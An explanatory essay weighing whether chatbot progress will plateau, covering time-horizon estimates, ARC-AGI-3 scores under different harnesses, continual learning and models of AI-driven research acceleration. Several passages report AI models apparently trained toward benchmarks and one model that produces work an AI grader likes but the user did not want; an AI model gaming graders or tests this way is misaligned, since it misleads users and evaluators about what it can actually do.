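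A separate test is relevant to the idea that base ability levelled off in late 2024. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers estimate that GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out any reasoning (its "chain of thought", or CoT). They also cite an AISI estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. Using data up to April 2026, they had expected such horizons to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

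This estimate is rough, because GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on the tests. Training a model to reason may also improve the answers it gives without visible reasoning, so the tests don't isolate improvement in the base model. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a base model that stopped improving two years earlier, and it suggests longer thinking is not the only source of recent gains.

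### Clean tasks and real work

The strongest evidence for the sceptics comes from AI companies' own records of their staff's use of agents. Benchmark tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check for success, whereas real requests are often vague, depend on unwritten knowledge and have no clear end point. Naam uses these records to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths inferred from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

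The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for impossible requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap is expected, because METR times skilled people who are new to a task. METR has estimated that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap.

For the question of a plateau, the growth of these real-world horizons matters more than their level. Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also shows a rapid rise on longer tasks:

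| Human time the task would take | Agents' success rate, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on tasks of 4 to 8 hours than they had on tasks half as long in March. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and they may have chosen harder ones as the agents improved, which would hide some progress. They may also have learned which tasks suit agents, which would exaggerate it.

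An 80% horizon can stay short even while agents learn to do much longer tasks. Suppose one task in five is too vague to complete, however short it is. Agents could then never succeed more than 80% of the time, and their 80% horizon would be close to zero even if they could finish every clear month-long task. In OpenAI's data, success varies by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users, and making the tasks shorter wouldn't remove all of those failures.

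METR's November update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR has no comparable scores for earlier years, so these results show a weakness but not yet a trend. If the next few generations of models still fail such tasks while their time horizons on checkable work keep doubling, that would be the first direct evidence of a plateau in abilities that the usual charts don't measure.

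## Are there abilities that more of the same training will not supply?

More training may fix a weakness in today's models. Chatbots will plateau short of general intelligence only if it requires some ability that today's training can't produce at any scale. Sceptics have proposed several candidates, from abstract reasoning to an understanding of the physical world. Models have since acquired some of these abilities, though usually because developers changed how they train or run them, not because they did more pre-training. The most convincing gap in late 2026 is that models don't keep learning from experience after their release.

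### Abstract rules and invented facts

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training examples. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it returned 1110. A person would have noticed that the output always equals the input. The network had learned each digit separately, and the last digit had always been 0.

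Marcus thinks more data widens the range of cases familiar to a network but never gives it rules that hold for every input. He also expects chatbots to keep inventing facts because, as he wrote in Communications of the ACM, the technology is built on "autocompletion, not factuality". He favours hybrid systems, which combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of conventional software.

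Marcus predicted in Fortune (2025) that reasoning models would improve in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of checked data, but would probably do badly in the open-ended real world. AI companies' own records fit this prediction fairly well, since agents succeed on much shorter tasks in real work than in tests.

Another of his examples is weaker. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he dismissed systems that cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Eight discs take 255 moves (2⁸ − 1), so a model that had learned the rule and got 99% of its moves right would finish without a mistake only 8% of the time. Failure therefore doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the rule.

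When GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games in September 2026, it invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and planned moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had long said that AI needs symbolic models of the world. The result may support his view that abstract reasoning requires such models, but it counts against his view that language models can't achieve that reasoning, unless OpenAI built in the symbolic machinery by hand. OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to tell whether it did.

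The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out years ago, in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, that most of the flaws on Marcus's lists soon disappeared in new models. Marcus agreed that correct answers had become more likely but saw no sign that models had gained a cognitive model of the world. His argument is hard to test if he can keep it each time a new model gets one of his examples right. He now asks how robust Astra's symbolic models are, a question that is easier to answer because researchers can keep changing the games.

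Invented facts have been harder to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 no credit for avoiding them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test in which one serious factual error, such as an invented citation, reduces a piece of work's score to zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so Fable must have passed less than half the time. But work can also fail this test by missing a requirement.

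### Is text enough?

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In his talks he has compared the training data of a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen:

model: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes

child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

By this estimate, a small child has taken in as much data through the eyes alone as a model gets from its training text, which no one could read in a thousand lifetimes. LeCun concludes that human-level AI needs a "world model", which predicts what will happen next and how actions would change it. He wants systems to predict an abstract summary of a scene. He doesn't think predicting every pixel of a video would work, because most visual detail is unpredictable.

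The byte count is weak evidence, because one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next. People blind from birth also develop normal intelligence with far less of this data, although they still learn by touching and moving things.

LeCun also made a more specific prediction in January 2022. He said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by 2023.

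A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has an accurate picture of the world, though. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that gave nearly perfect driving directions in New York without having formed an accurate map of the city. When the researchers closed some streets, its performance dropped sharply. Both LeCun and Marcus would predict this kind of failure, but the study is two years old and is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

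Developers now also train their models on images and video, and some adapt them to control robots. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That is useful, but the system still failed one time in 25 at a narrow job in a controlled setting, whereas a ten-year-old can help out in an unfamiliar kitchen.

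Most definitions of general intelligence don't require physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, deliberately leave movement and touch out of theirs. LeCun's argument therefore supports a plateau below AGI only if a lack of physical experience also damages a model's thinking.

### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, a computer scientist, has a different objection, that high scores are little evidence of intelligence because enough training data can produce skill at almost any fixed task. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skills. If two people reach the same standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is the better learner, even though they would do equally well in a tournament.

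To measure this kind of learning, Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI, now in its third version. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need no language or specialist knowledge, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and counting.

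| Version | What the solver must do | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a few pairs of grids | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Find and combine several rules | about 3% (May 2025) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

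The history of the first version of ARC-AGI supports both sides. Chollet said that more pre-training would not solve it, and he was right. In December 2024, however, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with much more computing power. o3 was still a language model, but it succeeded because of a new kind of training, in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, accepts that reasoning models have some ability to solve new problems but contends that they still depend on knowledge from training and on tasks with an exact check for success. People can reason about a subject they know little about, whereas a model needs developers to collect data and build checkers for each new field. If so, models should struggle in situations nobody has prepared them for.

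### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third version tests this with 135 original games, most of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, rules or goal, so the player has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

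The score depends on the number of actions, because a player who tries everything at random hasn't learned much. For each completed level,

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The human figure comes from a typical person among those who completed the level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as that person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The formula also limits the reward for using fewer actions. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

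These rules make an AI with a low score look less capable than it is. An AI that finished only the first level of every game, with 3.7 times as many actions as a person, would score 0.5%, about the same as the best model at launch. One that finished every level with four times as many actions as a person would score only 6%. A score can therefore jump from a few per cent to more than half because an AI that already solved many levels now needs fewer actions.

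The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it kept any game that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it had completed at every level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

Most of the progress came in one summer. The record on the shared set-up rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's own way of managing memory, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

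### Did the models learn, or practise?

Companies can also raise scores by training a model on many similar puzzles. They can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, even a private one may resemble those used in training. The foundation believes that something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone intended it. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the instructions didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colours its numbers stand for, yet the model's reasoning matched the numbers to the correct colours.

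The third version shows signs of the same problem. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of this type, although his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

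The foundation made its private games deliberately unlike the public ones, so practice on the public set can't fully explain Astra's score. But the action count starts at the first move of each game, so it excludes all earlier training. Chollet's original definition takes prior experience into account. Astra needed half as many moves as a person, but it may first have had far more practice at puzzles and games than any person could fit into a lifetime.

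It also cost more than human testers did. At the setting that scored 99.9%, ARC Prize spent nearly $19,000 on 55 games, or about $340 a game, but paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness is the software that passes information between a test and a model. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It keeps the notes that a model writes down but discards its hidden reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the hidden reasoning between moves and replaces the record with a summary when the record gets too long, which is called compaction.

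ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra reasoning made almost no difference with the adapter. Astra did worse without the adapter at maximum effort than with it at no reasoning effort. In the first two rows of the Standard column, Astra oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little, which may have the same cause. A model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible notes, which the Standard harness keeps. This is only a guess, because ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

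Both columns come from the same model with the same parameters. Astra could evidently work out nearly all the games, and it lost points on the Standard harness mainly because it lost its reasoning after each move and had only brief notes to go on. A person would struggle under those conditions too.

The adapter also contains no advice about the games, unlike some harnesses. The foundation tested a harness that Duke University researchers had built with a few public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. In that case, much of the intelligence came from the people who designed the harness. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that all of a company's customers can use and that were not developed for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on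 ARC-AGI-3*.

However, the 99.9% is a poor measure of progress. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the same harness. Better memory would have helped Sol too. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), preserved reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

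ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, where part of the challenge is deciding what to write down. That skill is reasonable to test, and Astra was still far from perfect at it. But it is hard to see why general intelligence should require a system to work without its normal memory.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the model that created AGI. ARC Prize makes no such claim, because its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. By late October, EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting the same two scores. According to Alberto Romero's *GPT-6 Astra*, a fourth version isn't due until early 2027.

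### Do models generalise worse than people?

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first, because companies design so much of their training around what tests measure. He expected current methods to keep improving for a while and then stall without producing a system that learns as people do.

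If he is right, models should do better on tests than in unfamiliar work, and their abilities should be uneven. Both were still true in late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wants. It also seems very good at producing work that an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. One would expect both weaknesses in a model trained too much for tests.

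OpenAI's own figures also show gaps in ordinary office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% correctly on all five attempts. Its accuracy on a single attempt would be about 91% if every question were equally hard and every attempt independent (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625), and 62.5% if it always got the same questions right and the same ones wrong. The true figure lies between the two, which is too low for anyone who can't check the answers to rely on.

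In an interview quoted by R&D World, Brockman called the technology "very jagged", superhuman at many tasks but still poor at some basic ones. But he expects AGI within a couple of years, because he thinks the technology's weakest abilities will improve until it can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

Uneven ability today is not good evidence of a permanent limit. In spring 2026, ARC-AGI-3 was the clearest example of a task that people found easy and the best models could hardly do, but six months later it no longer was. Sutskever's argument holds only if each new unfamiliar task remains as hard for models as the last, even as companies fix each weakness by training for it. The Witness results hint at this pattern, but they come from one small private test. Astra's performance on games designed to be unfamiliar suggests otherwise.

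### Learning after release

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, considers the lack of continual learning one of the main obstacles to AGI. In an October 2025 interview, also with Patel, he said that people can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. He described a model's parameters as a hazy recollection of its training data, and the text in front of it as its working memory. People turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge, perhaps during sleep, but a model has no equivalent step and starts each new conversation from the same parameters. Karpathy thought fixing this and other weaknesses would take about a decade.

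Patel compares the problem to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play until their first mistake, then sending them away and writing notes for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play well, however good the notes became. An employee is valuable after six months largely because of what they have learned on the job, and much of that is hard to write down.

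Learning after release differs from the other abilities chatbots are said to lack because more training before release can't supply it, even in principle. No training set contains what a company's clients will say next month. Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but new training tends to overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They would also have to store a separate version for each customer and check that each one was still safe after every change.

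The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2025 show how this gap compares with others. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
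| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Storage covers tasks such as recalling the gist of a story after a delay or following a user's corrections in later sessions without a reminder. It was the only ability on which GPT-5 still scored zero. Retrieval didn't improve either, because neither model earned any points for avoiding invented facts.

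These scores are more than a year old, and nobody appears to have scored 2026 models in the same way. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that on-the-spot reasoning would now score higher. The test doesn't check whether a model remembers a game afterwards, so the results don't show whether storage has improved.

Other researchers think the total makes this gap look too small. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed alone and still retain nothing from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with measures such as the geometric mean, which is found by multiplying the scores together and taking a root, so a single zero makes the result zero. For two abilities at 90% and 10%, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is √(90 × 10), or 30%.

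An AI system that cannot form lasting new memories might still be highly intelligent, but it might also be unable to replace most employees. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he could not live independently or learn a new profession.

### If developers add what is missing

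Developers already attach a memory to the model rather than wait for a better training method. A chatbot can save notes about a user, search its old conversations and summarise a long task as it goes. Reynolds calls this faking persistence. The difference from real persistence may not matter much for facts and preferences, since people rely on notebooks too. Notes work less well for skills, as Patel's analogy shows, and each summary loses detail. The most direct test would be to give an agent the same job for six months and measure whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

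Other kinds of additions have worked well. A small open model that plays each game by writing and running Python code won an ARC-AGI-3 contest in June 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). When researchers gave Astra a similar set-up, it wrote its own software for each game. In one maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added others for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols.

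Whether a neural network that writes and runs programs still belongs to the current approach is partly a matter of definition. Marcus could fairly call it a hybrid. A developer could reply that the same pre-trained network wrote the programs and determined when to use them. Marcus has never claimed that AGI is impossible, and in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) he describes language models as preparation for it.

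Additions to a model can also become part of the model itself. Outside researchers first asked finished models to reason step by step, and OpenAI later trained o1 to reason that way. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best ideas from today's harnesses will be built into models in the same way.

A useful definition of the current approach would include additions to a language model that developers can already make, such as search, code and written memory, and exclude those that still need a scientific advance. If the term covered only pre-training, the sceptics would probably be right, but companies stopped relying on pre-training alone in 2024. If it covered any system that contains a language model, the sceptics would have to show that no possible addition could work, which nobody has done.

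By that definition, continual learning that updates the model's parameters is still outside the current approach. How much this matters depends on how the forecaster defines general intelligence. Morris and colleagues require a "Competent AGI" to be able to learn new skills, and Astra can learn a new game in one sitting, but an employer would also want it to be better at the game the next day.

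## Can AI that helps with AI research offset the rising cost of progress?

Continual learning and the other missing abilities are research problems, and research tends to take more effort once people have made the easy discoveries. AI companies have coped so far by hiring more staff and buying more chips, but they can't keep increasing both at the present rate. AI could supply the extra effort if it took over enough of the research. It already does some of it, but the best available estimates, which are rough, suggest it doesn't yet do enough for progress to sustain itself.

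### Eighteen times the researchers

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tracked a simple ratio in several industries:

research productivity = growth rate / number of researchers

If this ratio stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology improving by the same percentage every year. Bloom and colleagues' clearest test of this is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In the 2017 working-paper version, they added up the relevant research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by a typical graduate's pay to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired.

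Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, while chips kept improving at about the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. Narrower and broader counts of the industry's research gave declines of between 8-fold and 26-fold. The estimated decline would be too large if the study missed a lot of early spending by small firms. The study also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and 41-fold since the 1930s for the American economy as a whole.

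This is good evidence that each gain takes more research than the last, but chips kept improving because the industry kept adding researchers. An 18-fold increase in research effort was enough to double the number of transistors on a chip every two years for 43 years, multiplying it about 3 million times. If every improvement in chips had brought a matching increase in the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up enormously. AI systems, unlike chips, can increasingly do research, so progress in AI could speed up despite similar diminishing returns.

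AI companies also increase their research effort much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this effort triples every year, based on the growth of staff and computing power. At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes about two years and eight months instead of 43 years.

### How fast do the methods improve?

Algorithmic progress, which cuts the computing power needed for a given result, is one measure of what all this effort achieves. Published estimates of its pace differ by a factor of 40:

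| What the estimate covers | Improvement per year | Compute needed halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pre-training of language models in general (2024) | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Scores across many tests (2025) | 6-fold | 5 months |
| All methods together (2026) | 10-fold | 4 months |
| Catching up with an existing model | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

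The threefold, sixfold and tenfold figures all come from Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training. It leaves out reinforcement learning and most of the other work that now follows pre-training, though those later stages also affect test scores.

The first two rows come from a 2025 study led by Hans Gundlach, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. The study found that new methods, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the apparent gains from better methods may therefore depend on bigger budgets, and would shrink if budgets stopped growing.

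Catch-up progress, the drop in computation needed to match an existing model, is poor evidence against a plateau. Suppose a company trains the first model to reach a certain score with 10²⁶ operations, and a rival matches it a year later with 6 × 10²⁴. That is roughly a 16-fold improvement, but the rival knew that the score was possible and may have trained its model on the first model's answers. Catch-up could continue at this pace for some time after the best models had stopped improving.

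Limited data weakens all these estimates. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that computing power doesn't explain, but since 2024 companies have published little about the computing power behind their models.

### When does progress feed itself?

The research equation from the discussion of compute slowdowns gives a condition for progress that sustains itself. Let *A* be the quality of the methods, as before, but let *E* now stand for research effort of every kind:

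growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Again, *λ* reflects how much extra effort helps, and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose AI does all the research. If the methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β)

If *λ* is greater than *β*, the growth rate rises as the methods improve. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, so growth is exponential. If *λ* is smaller, the growth rate falls as the methods improve.

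*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to estimates for three areas of AI research. The central estimates of *λ*/*β* lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean progress speeds up, but the 90% ranges for two of the areas extend below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, which probably makes research effort look more productive than it was.

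Averaged over the three areas, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, a difference of 0.39, so each doubling of *A* takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. The table compares this with two less favourable cases. In each, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current pace according to the sixfold estimate.

| λ − β | Time for the ninth doubling | Time for all nine doublings (512-fold) |
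|---|---|---|
| 0.39 (average of the central estimates) | 16 days | 17 months |
| 0 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| −0.27 (near the bottom of one area's range) | 20 months | 8 years |

In the first row, methods improve more than ten times as fast after 17 months as at the start. Two months later, the formula reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible and that the equation must break down before then. Genewein and colleagues note that such growth usually becomes an S-curve when it reaches physical limits, but nobody knows where that would happen for AI research.

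The last row may be more relevant to whether progress will plateau. Each doubling of *A* takes longer than the last, but *A* has no ceiling and grows roughly with the 3.7th power of time. If research effort were fixed and *β* were 1, *A* would grow only linearly. AI systems that do research could therefore offset much of its rising difficulty without setting off an explosion.

### How a shortage of compute tightens the condition

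Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other models that it never released. Suppose research effort depends on AI labour, which grows with *A*, and on a fixed amount of compute for experiments, *X*:

E = A^a × X^(1−a)

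Here *a* is the weight of labour, between 0 and 1. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(aλ−β), so progress speeds up only if *λ*/*β* exceeds 1/*a*. With equal weights, *λ*/*β* would have to exceed 2, which is above all three central estimates. At the average values of *λ* and *β*, *a* would have to exceed 0.72.

Even this formula is optimistic, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If labour can't replace chips so easily, extra AI researchers will eventually have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily one can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that a runaway loop is impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Experiments may not need to grow that much, since scaling laws already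 let researchers predict some results of large runs from small ones.

A fixed supply of chips could also make better methods useless. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which *T* is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further has no effect until the developer gets more chips, so a developer with a fixed budget would hit a ceiling. But researchers may have favoured methods that suit large budgets because their budgets kept growing, in which case they might find others if that growth stopped.

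Time is another constraint, because large training runs can take three months or more. In the most favourable row of the table, the ninth doubling takes 16 days, so it would end before such a run finished. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, but it is unclear how much they could improve it that way.

Better AI also creates a feedback loop by bringing in revenue that companies can spend on chips. This loop is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

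### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how quickly the company's work has changed. Until 2025, staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their files by hand. Coding agents then began to write and edit whole files. The figures below are all self-reported. Most appear in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, and the last comes from a chart that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog (2026).

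| Company | Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits (January 2025) | Over 90% (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Days of agent work per day of human work in research | | 5.7 (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | Typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents | Near $0 (February 2026) | About $600 (August 2026) |

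Claude "leads" a piece of work when it does the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate the work, so the 26% figure depends on how accurately Claude rates its own work.

These figures also measure how much the companies use AI, not how much faster they make progress. In ordinary software, a large increase in code led to a much smaller increase in releases. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and nothing else got faster, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI helps with most of the other work too, but people still slow that work down. Anthropic says that Claude's sessions wait for human input about 80% of the time.

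When Anthropic published its 26% figure in September, it also said it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration in progress. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR thinks AI agents are probably contributing to a near-doubling later found in the pace of Anthropic's capability index. They also report that Anthropic has announced it may soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". More chips and staff could also explain part of the speed-up.

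OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. By OpenAI's own measurements, its agents still failed in October at about two-thirds of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Good engineers, weaker scientists

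Independent tests suggest that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. The test covered only two cases, and stronger models have come out since. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review, but at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower.

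Anthropic's tests of judgement, also self-reported, had more favourable results. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project, and Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

METR has tried to estimate the dollar value of AI's contribution by studying a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. So far, 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimates that people needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% gain, The Decoder reports. Much of that time went to ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to try to improve on a recent record, enough to pay people for about a 4% gain. Agents have made only small contributions so far.

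*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that helps with AI research to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, a company that starts using agents will see a burst of improvements, then a slowdown once the agents have found all the improvements they can. A better model could then find a few more improvements and start another burst.

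### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use available estimates to test whether progress could sustain itself. They estimate that research effort and the quality of the methods both triple each year, so 1% more effort makes the methods about 1% better. They also estimate that a 1% improvement in methods adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For progress to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would therefore have to increase research effort by about 15%.

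To see how close AI is to this threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. A year later, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

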